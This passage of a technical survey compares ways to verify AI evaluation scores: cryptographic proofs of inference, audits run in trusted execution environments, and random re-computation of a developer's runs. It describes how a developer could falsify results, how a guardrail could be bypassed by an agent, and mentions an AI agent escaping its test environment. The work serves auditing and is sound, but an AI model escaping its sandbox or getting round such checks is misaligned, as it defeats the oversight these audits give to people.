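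FlashProve's overhead relative to ordinary use is close to Sable's. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve takes 72 times the GPU time of a standard 8-bit setup on average, and 94 times at the heaviest load. The comparable figure for Sable is 90 times, rather than 41 to 50, because it is also measured against ordinary 8-bit software.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists several limits of FlashProve that Anthropic acknowledges. The system handles at most 1,024 tokens and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and the time it takes to produce a proof might leak some information about the weights.

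The developer also has to decide before the test whether to produce proofs. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point version of the model with the choices of the integer version, and none matched at every position. A developer that has already run the test with the floating-point version therefore has to generate the answers again with the integer version before it can produce proofs.

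If the model reasons before it answers, checking one token is not enough. FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a reply, and Anthropic found that using it made no measurable difference in speed. But it accepts some tokens that were not the model's first choice. A malicious developer might use this to steer the reasoning towards a wrong answer. How far the developer could steer it would depend on how much deviation the parties allow.

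### Building and reviewing the software

Most of the engineering work comes before the first audit. Sable needed its own programs both to run the model and to generate proofs. Solberg improved the software to cut the time for a 4,096-token proof from about 134 seconds to 92.5 on the same GPU, and abandoned several other changes that didn't help. A new type of model needs new constraints. For Qwen3, Solberg had to add constraints for an extra normalisation step and for choosing between experts.

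An error in those constraints could let a false score pass verification, so someone independent has to review them. Anthropic used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound and hides the weights. Anthropic also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++ for daily use, and both gave the same result on every test proof.

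Help Net Security notes that the system exists as a paper, a set of Lean statements and working code, and that Anthropic does not promise that all three match. A reviewer still has to read the Lean statements by hand. The program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee, although an error in it is more likely to make the proof of a correct run fail than to help a false proof pass.

According to Ticong, Anthropic also describes the software as an unmaintained research artefact. A developer using it for regular audits would have to adapt it to its own models and pay for the upkeep. None of the published work estimates this cost, but a few months of specialist work would cost far more than the GPU time for an audit of 1,000 questions.

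### Proving the original floating-point model

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, tries to avoid the integer model. The developer runs its model as usual, records the intermediate values, and then proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation are correct to within normal floating-point rounding error.

The guarantee is much weaker than Sable's. With the default settings, a developer can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens in a reply, and still pass. Song instead had in mind a company that secretly uses a smaller or cruder model to save money. That substitution makes nearly every piece of the calculation wrong, so the random checks would almost certainly find it.

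A developer could falsify a test score without saving any computing, by running the real model, letting it reason for 2,000 tokens, and changing only the final letter. Song states that the system does not protect against such small changes. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would raise the number of random checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6, but the developer could still replace up to 199 of the 2,000 tokens.

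The system is also slow so far. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song reports 1.49 seconds for part of the work on a model with 30 billion parameters, but that proof covers a much narrower claim and uses public weights.

### Published times and what they cover

Earlier systems were slower or worked only on small models. Solberg gives figures for two of them. zkLLM (2024) took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. zkGPT (2025) took 21.8 seconds with GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, but its developers did not state the number of tokens.

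The times below belong to different claims, so the table is not a ranking.

| System | What the proof covers | Model and hardware | Text | Proving time | Weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | The model's calculation, with approximations for functions such as softmax | LLaMa-2-13B; one A100 GPU | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | The model's calculation, also with approximations | GPT-2; 16-core processor | Not stated | 21.8 seconds | Yes |
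| Sable (2026) | Every token of the reply, the random sampling and the stopping rule | Qwen2.5-32B; one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | One token per request, the model's first choice | Llama 4 Maverick; one H100 GPU | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds | Yes, but not the architecture |
| FlashProve-Next (2026) | Random pieces of a floating-point calculation, with errors allowed below a threshold | Qwen3-0.6B; one RTX 6000D GPU | One reply | 450 seconds | Yes |

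Solberg also divides each time by the number of parameters and tokens. By that measure, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. Part of the difference comes from Solberg's newer GPU, which has 3.5 times as many cores as the one used for zkLLM and a higher clock speed. zkLLM also hides the weights, which takes extra work.

Some published figures measure something other than the developer's work. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an informal survey, gives 24 milliseconds for NanoZK, another system from 2026. This is the time to verify the proof for one layer of a model, and doesn't include the time the developer needs to produce it. DeepProve, also from 2026, aims to prove every generated token in a reply, as Sable does.

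The start-up Attestable claims results in the same range as FlashProve's. It reports 53 to 77 tokens a second and a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and describes its benchmarks as early results on a single H100. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical. Infobae notes that the company has not published its code, so outsiders cannot check the speed or, more importantly, whether a false answer could pass verification.

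### Longer texts, agents and larger models

A language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length of the sequence. Sable took 398 seconds for one sequence of 16,384 tokens but only 253 seconds for four sequences of 4,096, although the total number of tokens was the same. One thousand of the longer sequences would take about 110 GPU-hours and cost $276.

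The two measurements allow a rough estimate for longer texts. The long sequence has about 134 million pairs of tokens, and the four short ones have about 34 million in total. The extra 100 million pairs added 144 seconds, or about 1.4 seconds per million. A sequence of 131,072 tokens has about 8.6 billion pairs, which at that rate would take some 12,300 seconds. The rest of the work grows in proportion to the length and would add about 1,400 seconds. The proof would then take 3.8 hours and cost $9.50, and 1,000 such proofs would cost $9,500.

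This extrapolates well beyond anything Solberg measured, and the current software could not handle a run that large. A trial run on 32,768 tokens with just four of the model's layers used up the GPU's 96 GB of memory almost at once. A full run would require splitting the work across several GPUs or reducing memory use.

Tests of AI agents, which do long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line, use far more text than multiple-choice tests. In its cyber test, the UK AI Security Institute gave a model a budget of up to 100 million tokens. If a single attempt used the full budget, and each token was counted once, a proof would cost about $1,100 at Sable's best measured rate, or about $7,300 by the estimate above for sequences of 131,072 tokens. Proofs for an evaluation with 50 tasks and ten attempts at each could therefore cost between $500,000 and $3.6 million, as much as an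 entire audit or more.

A proof of correct execution would show that the model produced a certain command in response to a certain text, but not that the command ran or that the tool returned the result in the transcript. A developer that wanted its agent to fail could feed it false error messages, and every proof would still be valid. The auditor would therefore need separate evidence of what the tools did.

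The cost also depends on the size of the model. Companies rarely publish the size of their largest models, so any estimate is speculative. If one of these models used 200 billion parameters for every token and Sable's time grew in proportion, each request of 4,096 tokens would take about nine and a half minutes, and the 1,000 requests would cost about $390. The required memory would also grow.

A mixture of experts reduces proving time by less than it reduces the number of active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token, a tenth as many as Qwen2.5-32B uses, but its proof took 84.7 seconds, compared with 92.5 for Qwen2.5-32B. This is because the developer has to handle the commitment to all the weights, and the work of comparing tokens does not shrink. Running four sequences together helped Qwen3-30B-A3B more than Qwen2.5-32B, because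 the sequences share the work on the weights.

The extra computation needed to hide the weights is harder to estimate. Sable would need random masking throughout the protocol. Solberg describes this masking as a combination of known methods but has not built it. FlashProve includes such masking and is about as fast as Sable per active parameter and token. This suggests secrecy need not make the proofs dramatically slower, but FlashProve works with short texts and different hardware, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of masking.

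### Proofs about training

A proof of an evaluation covers only the model's forward calculation, from prompt to output, while a proof of training also has to cover every update to the weights.

In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished model, and the auditor then chooses the test texts. The developer proves the model's score on them without revealing the weights. The paper calls this a proof of training, but it does not cover any of the training updates. In the example audit, it would help establish the score of 540 but not how the developer had trained the model.

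Proofs that leave out the training steps need less computation, and the amount does not depend on how long training lasted. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens. These times come from tests of the main components of the calculation rather than complete proofs of an audit. Verification takes less than half a second.

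Systems that prove the training itself are much slower. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, which takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a modest image classifier. The ZkAudit experiments also covered only proofs of single steps.

Suppose a developer trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on 10 trillion tokens. At Sable's best rate, proving only the forward calculation would take about 43 million GPU-hours and cost $107 million. Proving the weight updates would add to that. This is again an extrapolation, and Sable was not built for training, but it suggests why nobody has produced such a proof.

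There are also designs for proving large pre-training runs, the first and longest stage of training. The developer would fix the training specification in advance and commit to intermediate results during the run. Inspectors would observe network traffic between machines, and a proof would check the actual floating-point arithmetic. This would cover how the developer produced the weights, but it would have to start before training, so it could not help an auditor who arrived after the model was finished.

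### From impractical to possible for short tests

In 2025, AI governance researchers commonly judged zero-knowledge proofs promising but impractical for frontier models. Technical papers agreed well into 2026. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described such proofs as infeasible for large models. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), who propose checking a random sample of the calculation instead, say existing systems add hundreds of seconds to each query for models with billions of parameters.

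The later results overturn that judgement for short tests. A developer with a suitable model can now prove in a few GPU-hours that it computed 1,000 one-letter answers correctly, without revealing its weights. According to Infobae, Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model. FlashProve processes 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds when it handles many requests together.

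The old judgement still holds for training runs and largely for long agent tests. It also holds when a developer insists on testing its exact floating-point model, because the only system here that covers such a model could accept a changed answer.

Companies may have their own reasons to pay for the engineering. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about AI verification, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods. Besides helping auditors, such proofs could alert a company to an insider who had tampered with its model. Before releasing FlashProve, Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype, but according to Ticong it has not announced any plan to use the system in its commercial Claude services.

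## Running the audit inside attested hardware

Running the audit in a trusted execution environment (TEE) takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof. A recent GPU can run as part of a TEE and lose only a few percent of its speed. The developer can also test its original floating-point model, and the auditor can keep the questions secret from the developer. But both sides have to trust the company that made the chip, and the auditor has to trust that nobody has tampered with the machine.

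### The steps of Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues designed a full protocol for such an audit, Attestable Audits. In the running example it would work like this:

1. *The TEE starts from a public image.* The image is a file with the operating system and the program that will manage the audit. Anyone can build it from the published source code and work out what its hash should be.
2. *The TEE attests to a key.* It creates a fresh pair of keys. The chip signs a statement containing the hash of the loaded image and the public key, and the private key never leaves the TEE.
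3. *The developer sends the weights.* It first checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. Then it encrypts the weights so that only this TEE can read them.
4. *The auditor sends the tests.* It makes the same checks, then encrypts and sends the 1,000 questions, the answer key and the scoring code.
5. *The TEE runs the test in a sandbox,* a closed-off area that prevents faulty or hostile code from either side from interfering with the rest of the TEE's software.
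6. *The TEE publishes the score* in a public log, with an attestation that covers the model and the tests, and shuts down.

Each party still has some ways to cheat or cause damage.

| Step | Developer, if it runs the machine | Auditor | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Load a different image, which changes the hash | Miss a flaw in the public code | Ship firmware with a hidden flaw |
| Attest | Resend an old attestation | Skip the checks | Certify an ordinary computer as a TEE |
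| Send weights | Send a weakened model | See only encrypted data | Read the weights, with help from whoever runs the machine |
| Send tests | See the size of the encrypted file | Send questions other than the ones it committed to | Read the questions, with the same help |
| Run | Cut the power or tamper with the hardware | Write scoring code that leaks part of the weights | Exploit a hidden flaw to change the answers |
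| Publish | Block the result | Dispute or ignore the result | Help to forge a different score |

Some of these gaps are easy to close. The auditor can stop the developer from resending an old attestation by supplying a random number that the new one must contain. Schnabl and colleagues leave this kind of protection out of their description but say a real system needs it. The auditor can also compare the hash of the weights with the developer's earlier commitment to detect whether the weights were switched after that commitment.

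The developer can't easily rerun the audit in secret, because the TEE creates new keys each time it starts and the auditor would have to encrypt and send the questions again. But a developer that sees a score it dislikes could block it and claim that the machine crashed. If the TEE encrypted the score so that the auditor saw it first, the developer would not know which results to block.

The developer also needs protection from the auditor's code, which it may not be allowed to read. A score between 0 and 1,000 can carry only about 10 bits of information, too little to reveal anything useful about the weights. The full text of 1,000 answers could carry much more, so the parties should agree in advance on what may leave the TEE.

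According to the paper's text, the final attestation binds the model, the tests and the result together. In the last step of the published pseudocode, however, the chip signs only the hashes of the model and the tests, and the TEE publishes the result separately. If a programmer implemented this literally, whoever relays the messages could change a score of 640 to 540 and the signature would still be valid. Including the score in the signed data would fix this.

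An optional protocol lets the developer quantise its model inside a TEE before the audit. The attestation then shows that the quantised model came from the original. Another protocol lets customers check that they are using the audited model.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE for rented servers, which runs on ordinary processors without a GPU. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, with its weights reduced to 4 bits each to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, XSum (which tests news summarising) and ToxicChat (which checks for toxic replies).

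For comparison, the same 4-bit model ran on two ordinary servers, one with as many processor cores as the enclave and one with the same hourly price. A 16-bit version also ran on a GPU.

| | Enclave | Server, same cores | Server, same hourly price | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
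| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure matches the ordinary server with the same number of cores, which cost $2.61 against the GPU's $0.12. The enclave itself cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as the GPU.

Most of that difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary server. It cost about twice as much because it needed a larger machine, part of which had to stay outside the enclave.

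Suppose the model in the example reasons for 2,000 tokens before each of its 1,000 answers. At these rates, the enclave would take nearly 13 days and cost $116, and the GPU would take under three hours and cost $2.40. Even $116 is negligible in an audit budget. The enclave's bigger problems are the delay and its memory limit, which rules out large models.

The two ordinary servers had MMLU scores similar to the enclave's with the same 4-bit weights, so the enclave's lower score doesn't show that the TEE made the model less accurate. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap between these three runs and the GPU run to lower precision and a difference in context size, the amount of text the model can process at once.

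The three 4-bit runs also differed from each other by up to four points, which is about what chance would produce with 500 questions.

Leaving out unreadable replies had an even larger effect, raising the enclave's MMLU score from 51.4% to 57.4%. An attestation shows which scoring code ran, but the parties still have to agree on how that code should treat such replies.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

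Chip makers call the use of TEEs *confidential computing*. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support it. A TEE on the main processor checks the GPU's attestation and then exchanges encrypted data with the GPU. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version of their system to have an overhead as low as five times, and noted that the technology did not yet work across several GPUs. Measurements from 2026 show much better results for both overhead and multi-GPU support.

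*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Intel TDX is the TEE on the main processor. At a fixed request rate, the average wait for the first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and 27.8% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the slower speed, measured in confidential mode. Relative to the ordinary speed, throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5%. The larger figures are still useful for budgeting because they show how much more GPU time the same work would take. Wang and colleagues ran the tests with Secure Boot switched off. Secure Boot prevents a machine from starting unauthorised software, so an audit might need a stricter configuration.

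The overhead can be much smaller on newer chips. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with and without protection on a machine with eight Nvidia B200s. They traced the slowdown to two main causes.

- *Commands to the GPU.* The main processor sends the GPU a stream of small commands, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each. In one test the software sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds per step. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a single batch removes most of this delay.
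- *Links between GPUs.* When several GPUs share a model, they constantly exchange intermediate results. Encrypting this traffic reduces the speed of the links by about 10% to 18%.

Some standard software also made the GPU wait after each step while the new token travelled back to the main processor, but a patch fixed this.

| Setup | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One H100, two models (Wang and colleagues) | 15.0% and 17.5% |
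| One B200, unpatched software (Asad and Grunseid) | 34–39% |
| One B200, patched software (Asad and Grunseid) | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, model with 229 billion parameters (Asad and Grunseid) | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, same model (Asad and Grunseid) | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, training (Asad and Grunseid) | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from a low figure, but they publish the poor results too and explain how to avoid them. They did not test whether the protection works or measure how long attestation and start-up take.

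The figures for several GPUs assume fairly long replies. With eight GPUs, the loss fell from about 14% for 256-token replies to about 1% for 2,048-token replies. A test with one-letter answers might lose more than 14%, but on a job of a few GPU-hours that would add only a few dollars.

A single machine can now hold a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Asad and Grunseid also ran Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters, on their eight GPUs, but they did not test models spread over several machines. Trask and colleagues, who ran the pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, expect evaluations of the largest models to need clusters of attested machines. They have not yet built such clusters.

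### Pilots with AI institutes and companies

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for sharing confidential data, worked on the first pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which used only public material. The team tested GPT-2, a small model, on five rows of a biology dataset. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, including only 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the data and run the model.

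*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced the Gemini pilot, in which both sides used confidential assets. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested the model on AILuminate questions that no model had processed before. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or replies. PySyft, OpenMined's software, ran code only after both parties had approved it.

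Code is difficult to approve when it is a trade secret. PySyft addresses this by letting a party black out sensitive passages. Another program checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of the approved operations can send data out of the TEE, so evaluators can be fairly confident that the hidden code will not leak their questions.

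The Gemini pilot did not fully achieve this. Rewriting Google's software to use only approved operations would have been too much work, so some of the code remained uninspected. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also could not rebuild the exact operating-system image, because the build process uses private signing keys. They can therefore use a matching hash to confirm that the TEE loaded a particular image, but they can't independently confirm which source code produced it.

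Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so Google was the developer, the cloud operator and part of the checking process. This setup protects well against questions accidentally ending up in training data, which was its main purpose. It gives much weaker protection against a malicious developer, because the auditor has to trust Google's services to check Google's own test.

Trask and colleagues report neither the scores nor the overhead they measured. They cite a 2023 Nvidia article for the claim that overhead is below 5%, and say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

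The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation will work with OpenMined on evaluations that keep the model, data or questions confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. Anthropic has explored using a small trusted program to load and run its models, because some AI chips do not fully support confidential computing.

### What an attestation of running code proves

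An attestation can show which program produced a result, but not whether that program works well. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with *guardrails*, programs that check an AI agent's actions or replies for safety. Developers often claim to use a guardrail, but customers cannot confirm that it ran.

In one system, the developer puts an open-source guardrail in a trusted execution environment (TEE), along with a program that passes all messages through the guardrail. The TEE records the hash of this code. The developer then loads its agent, which stays secret. For each reply, the chip signs the code hash together with a hash of the customer's message and the reply. The customer can check the signature offline.

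Jin and colleagues ran a guardrail inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on the messaging service Telegram. They altered the guardrail code, the attestation or the reply in 210 trials, and the check detected the change every time. The TEE made the guardrail and the replies 25% to 38% slower. Creating an attestation took about a tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent because the whole guardrail program had to fit in the TEE's memory.

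The signature is no evidence that the reply is safe, for several reasons.

- *The guardrail makes mistakes.* Llama Guard 3, one of the two they tested, missed 46% of the unsafe content.
- *The developer can get around it.* Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can practise until it finds harmful replies that pass.
- *The measured program may have a flaw.* The TEE doesn't include the private agent in its hash. If the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail.
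- *Some of the work happens elsewhere.* Both the agent's language model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard 3 ran on outside servers. The attestation shows which service the program called, but the customer still has to trust that service.

The last limit is especially important for audits. If a test program in a TEE sends its 1,000 questions to the developer's ordinary API, the attestation can confirm the questions, the replies and the scoring, but not which weights produced the replies, so the model has to run inside the TEE too. As with a cryptographic proof, the auditor has to review the scoring program beforehand.

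### Trusting the chip maker

Every attestation depends on secrets that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The manufacturer also issues certificates that identify genuine chips. Anyone who obtained the keys for issuing these certificates could pass off an ordinary computer as a TEE, collect both the weights and the questions, and sign any score.

Trask and colleagues describe the assumption that the manufacturer and whoever runs the machine will not collude. This is reasonable for most company audits, since a chip maker would risk its whole business by helping one customer pass a test. It is less reasonable if the manufacturer is also the cloud operator, as Amazon is in the Attestable Audits prototype, or has a large stake in the developer. Two rival states would probably not accept it, because the chip maker has to obey the laws of one of them.

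Outsiders also cannot rebuild the chip's lowest layer of software, its firmware, because the source code is secret. Trask and colleagues point out that every customer's chip runs the same firmware, so a machine's operator cannot use a special version against one victim. But a single flaw in that shared firmware could affect every audit on that type of chip.

### When the developer owns the machine

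TEEs became popular as a way to protect customers from their cloud provider. A cloud provider has little reason to attack its customers' data and would lose business if caught. But the developer in an audit may have a strong reason to change the result, and if it owns the machine, its staff can take the hardware apart in private.

Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on commercial TEEs. A successful attack could expose the audit questions or, if it revealed the chip's signing key, let the developer forge attestations. The auditor might not notice, so even a developer that cheats only when it expects not to be caught might take the risk.

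The attestation includes the firmware version, so the auditor can reject any version that hasn't been patched against known flaws. The auditor should also recheck older results when researchers discover a new flaw, because the old signatures will still look valid. Patches don't help against a flaw that only the developer knows about.

The parties can run the same audit on trusted execution environments (TEEs) from different manufacturers, so that a developer has to break all of them to forge the result. But every TEE receives the weights and the questions, and one broken TEE is enough to leak them. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of breaking each of two TEEs, independently. Using both instead of one lowers its chance of forging the result from 10% to 1%, but raises its chance of seeing the questions from 10% to 19%. The two scores may also differ slightly because of floating-point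 rounding.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests physical inspections and data centres that all parties trust. It also describes a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and monitor its work, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The report estimates that one version could be ready in under two years and then added to existing chips. Some proposals for supervised sites also include taps on the network cables.

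For an ordinary company audit, it would be simpler to rent the machine from a cloud provider with no stake in the result. The developer would then have no physical access to the chip and would need help from the provider's staff to tamper with it. The 2024 pilot used Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither Anthropic nor the UK institute.

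## Recomputing a random sample of the developer's runs

An auditor can also check a score by having a trusted party recompute part of the test with the developer's original floating-point model.

In the running example, the procedure has five steps:

1. *The developer runs the test and keeps a record of each run,* with the prompt, the full reply, the random seed and the settings.
2. *It commits to all 1,000 records* in a Merkle tree and sends the auditor the root.
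3. *The two sides draw the sample* with a joint random number.
4. *The developer opens the chosen records.*
5. *A trusted party repeats those runs* with weights that match the developer's earlier commitment, and compares the results.

If the sample were drawn before the developer committed to its answers, the developer could run the sampled questions honestly and make up the other answers. An auditor that is allowed to read all 1,000 replies can score them itself, so only the replies need a spot check, not the scores.

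### How many runs to repeat

Suppose the developer has altered a fraction *f* of the runs. A run picked at random is then genuine with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent picks are all genuine with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The probability of finding at least one altered run is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If the developer altered 5% of the runs, 59 checks give a 95% chance of detection, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If it altered 1%, the auditor needs 299 checks. As a rule of thumb, 95% detection takes about 3/*f* checks, however many runs there are in total. (If the auditor never picks the same run twice, 57 and 258 checks are enough for a test with 1,000 runs.)

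To lower its score from 640 to 599, the developer has to change 41 of the 1,000 answers. Repeating 50 randomly chosen runs would expose this about 88% of the time, and repeating 72 would raise that to 95%. Three would be enough to deter the covert developer in the earlier example, who stops benefiting from cheating once the chance of detection reaches 9.1%. Against a malicious developer, the auditor would have to repeat about 480 runs to lower the chance of missing all 41 changes to one in a trillion.

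The auditor can save work by sampling only the answers that help the developer. A developer that wants a low score would change right answers to wrong ones, so all 41 changes would be among the 401 answers recorded as wrong. About one in ten of those answers would have been changed, so checking 28 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one change.

Sampling works badly when the result is close to the passing threshold. If the true score is 600, the developer has to change only one answer to pass. An auditor who checks 59 answers would find that change 5.9% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it would require 950 checks, or 381 if the auditor samples only the answers reported as wrong. The same problem arises in tests where a single success is decisive. If an AI agent breaks out of its test environment in one of 500 attempts, the developer needs to falsify only one transcript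 to hide it.

When a single run can decide the audit's result, the auditor should have every run repeated or proved correct. Repeating a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions may take only a few GPU-hours. Sampling saves more compute in long agent tests, but a single run is also most likely to matter in those tests.

### Why honest reruns differ

Even an honest rerun may not match the original, because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. That order depends on the *kernels*, the small programs that carry out operations on a GPU. Serving software may choose different kernels for different GPUs or for different *batches*, the groups of requests that a GPU processes together. In some mixture-of-experts models, the other requests in a batch can also affect which experts process a token.

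*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times. The temperature was zero, so the model always picked the most probable token, but it still produced 80 different replies.

These differences start at only a few tokens. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing the batch rarely changes a token, and that when it does, the model usually rates two tokens almost equally. On Llama-3.1-8B, redoing the calculation reproducibly at 18.56% of the steps was enough to make whole replies reproducible.

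The trusted party feeds the developer's recorded text into the model and checks each token given the text before it. The auditor shouldn't compare whole replies, because one changed token can alter everything after it. According to Karvonen and colleagues, checking the recorded text is often three to five times faster than generating the reply again.

The auditor must then decide how much difference to accept. It can do honest runs on trusted machines, using every type of GPU and software that the protocol allows, and measure how much the results differ. It can also make deliberate changes to some runs, measure how much these differ from the honest ones, and set the threshold between the two groups.

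*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reports a wide gap between the effects of changing the batch size and changing the model. The researchers fed three-token sequences to small Llama and Qwen models and added up the differences between runs in the raw scores for all possible next tokens. Changing the batch size produced a total difference of at most 10.9. A single training step on one extra text produced at least 471, and switching to 8-bit weights produced at least 3,499. The researchers recommend a threshold of 15 to 20. An auditor can't just copy that threshold, because longer texts and different GPUs would produce larger differences even if the developer were honest.

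### TOPLOC's compact record of activations

The developer can make a rerun more informative by recording some of the model's *activations*, the intermediate values of its calculation. Storing all of them would take too much space. For Llama-3.1-8B, the last layer's values alone fill 8,192 bytes per token.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Once every 32 tokens, the developer keeps only the 128 largest values from the last layer, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. It then finds a polynomial that passes through these values and stores the coefficients, which take less space than a list of values and positions. If the model in the example reasons for 2,000 tokens before each answer, the records for all 1,000 replies take up about 16 MB.

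To check a record, the trusted party runs the model on the recorded text and compares the 128 values. Each value is a floating-point number, which consists of an exponent that gives its rough size and a string of digits. For ordinary 16-bit calculations, a record passes if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the digits of the other values are close enough.

Ong and colleagues tested three models on different GPUs and with different versions of the attention calculation, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. In honest runs, at most 28 exponents differed. When the developer's side added a hidden instruction to the prompt, at least 67 differed, even for a short instruction to praise tacos. With a different model, at least 125 differed. The method correctly classified every honest and altered run in these tests.

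That is encouraging, but the tests across GPUs used only 400 prompts for each model. Even with no false alarms in 1,200 replies, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 400. Ong and colleagues also acknowledge that the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations is small, and that slight fine-tuning or a minor change to the prompt is harder to detect.

The record also does not show how the developer chose the tokens, which is a more serious gap for an audit. The developer could let the real model reason, change the final letter from C to A, run the model on the altered text and record those activations, and the record would be valid. Ong and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which a model that needs less compute writes the reply and the model that needs more compute only produces the record.

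*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the use of TOPLOC outside the laboratory, in training a reasoning model. Computers that the training team did not control generated text for the training, and the team used TOPLOC to check this text up to 100 times faster than the computers could generate it. The computers' operators earned rewards for valid batches and incurred penalties for invalid ones, and they didn't know which batches the team would check.

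### Checking the sampled tokens

Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR to check the choice of tokens as well. It relies on a common sampling method in which the software adds a random number to the model's score for each token and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor with the same seed can generate the same random numbers and repeat the choice.

Suppose the model gives B a score of 4.0 and C a score of 3.8, and the seed adds 0.1 to B and 0.6 to C. The totals are 4.1 and 4.4, so the reply should contain C. If the developer reports B, its total is 0.3 below C's. Rounding that shifts scores by about 0.01 would not explain that choice.

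In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. To find a small change in how the model runs, the auditor averages the gaps over many tokens. The table shows roughly how many tokens Karvonen and colleagues needed to detect such changes at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they counted runs on two types of GPU as honest, which widened the range of acceptable differences.

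| Change by the developer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B, two GPU types |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit | 100–500 tokens | A few thousand |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 tokens | A few thousand |
| Stored results for earlier tokens cut to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 tokens | Found |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | At most a few thousand | Missed |
| Random choice between the two likeliest tokens, 1% of the time | Found | Missed |

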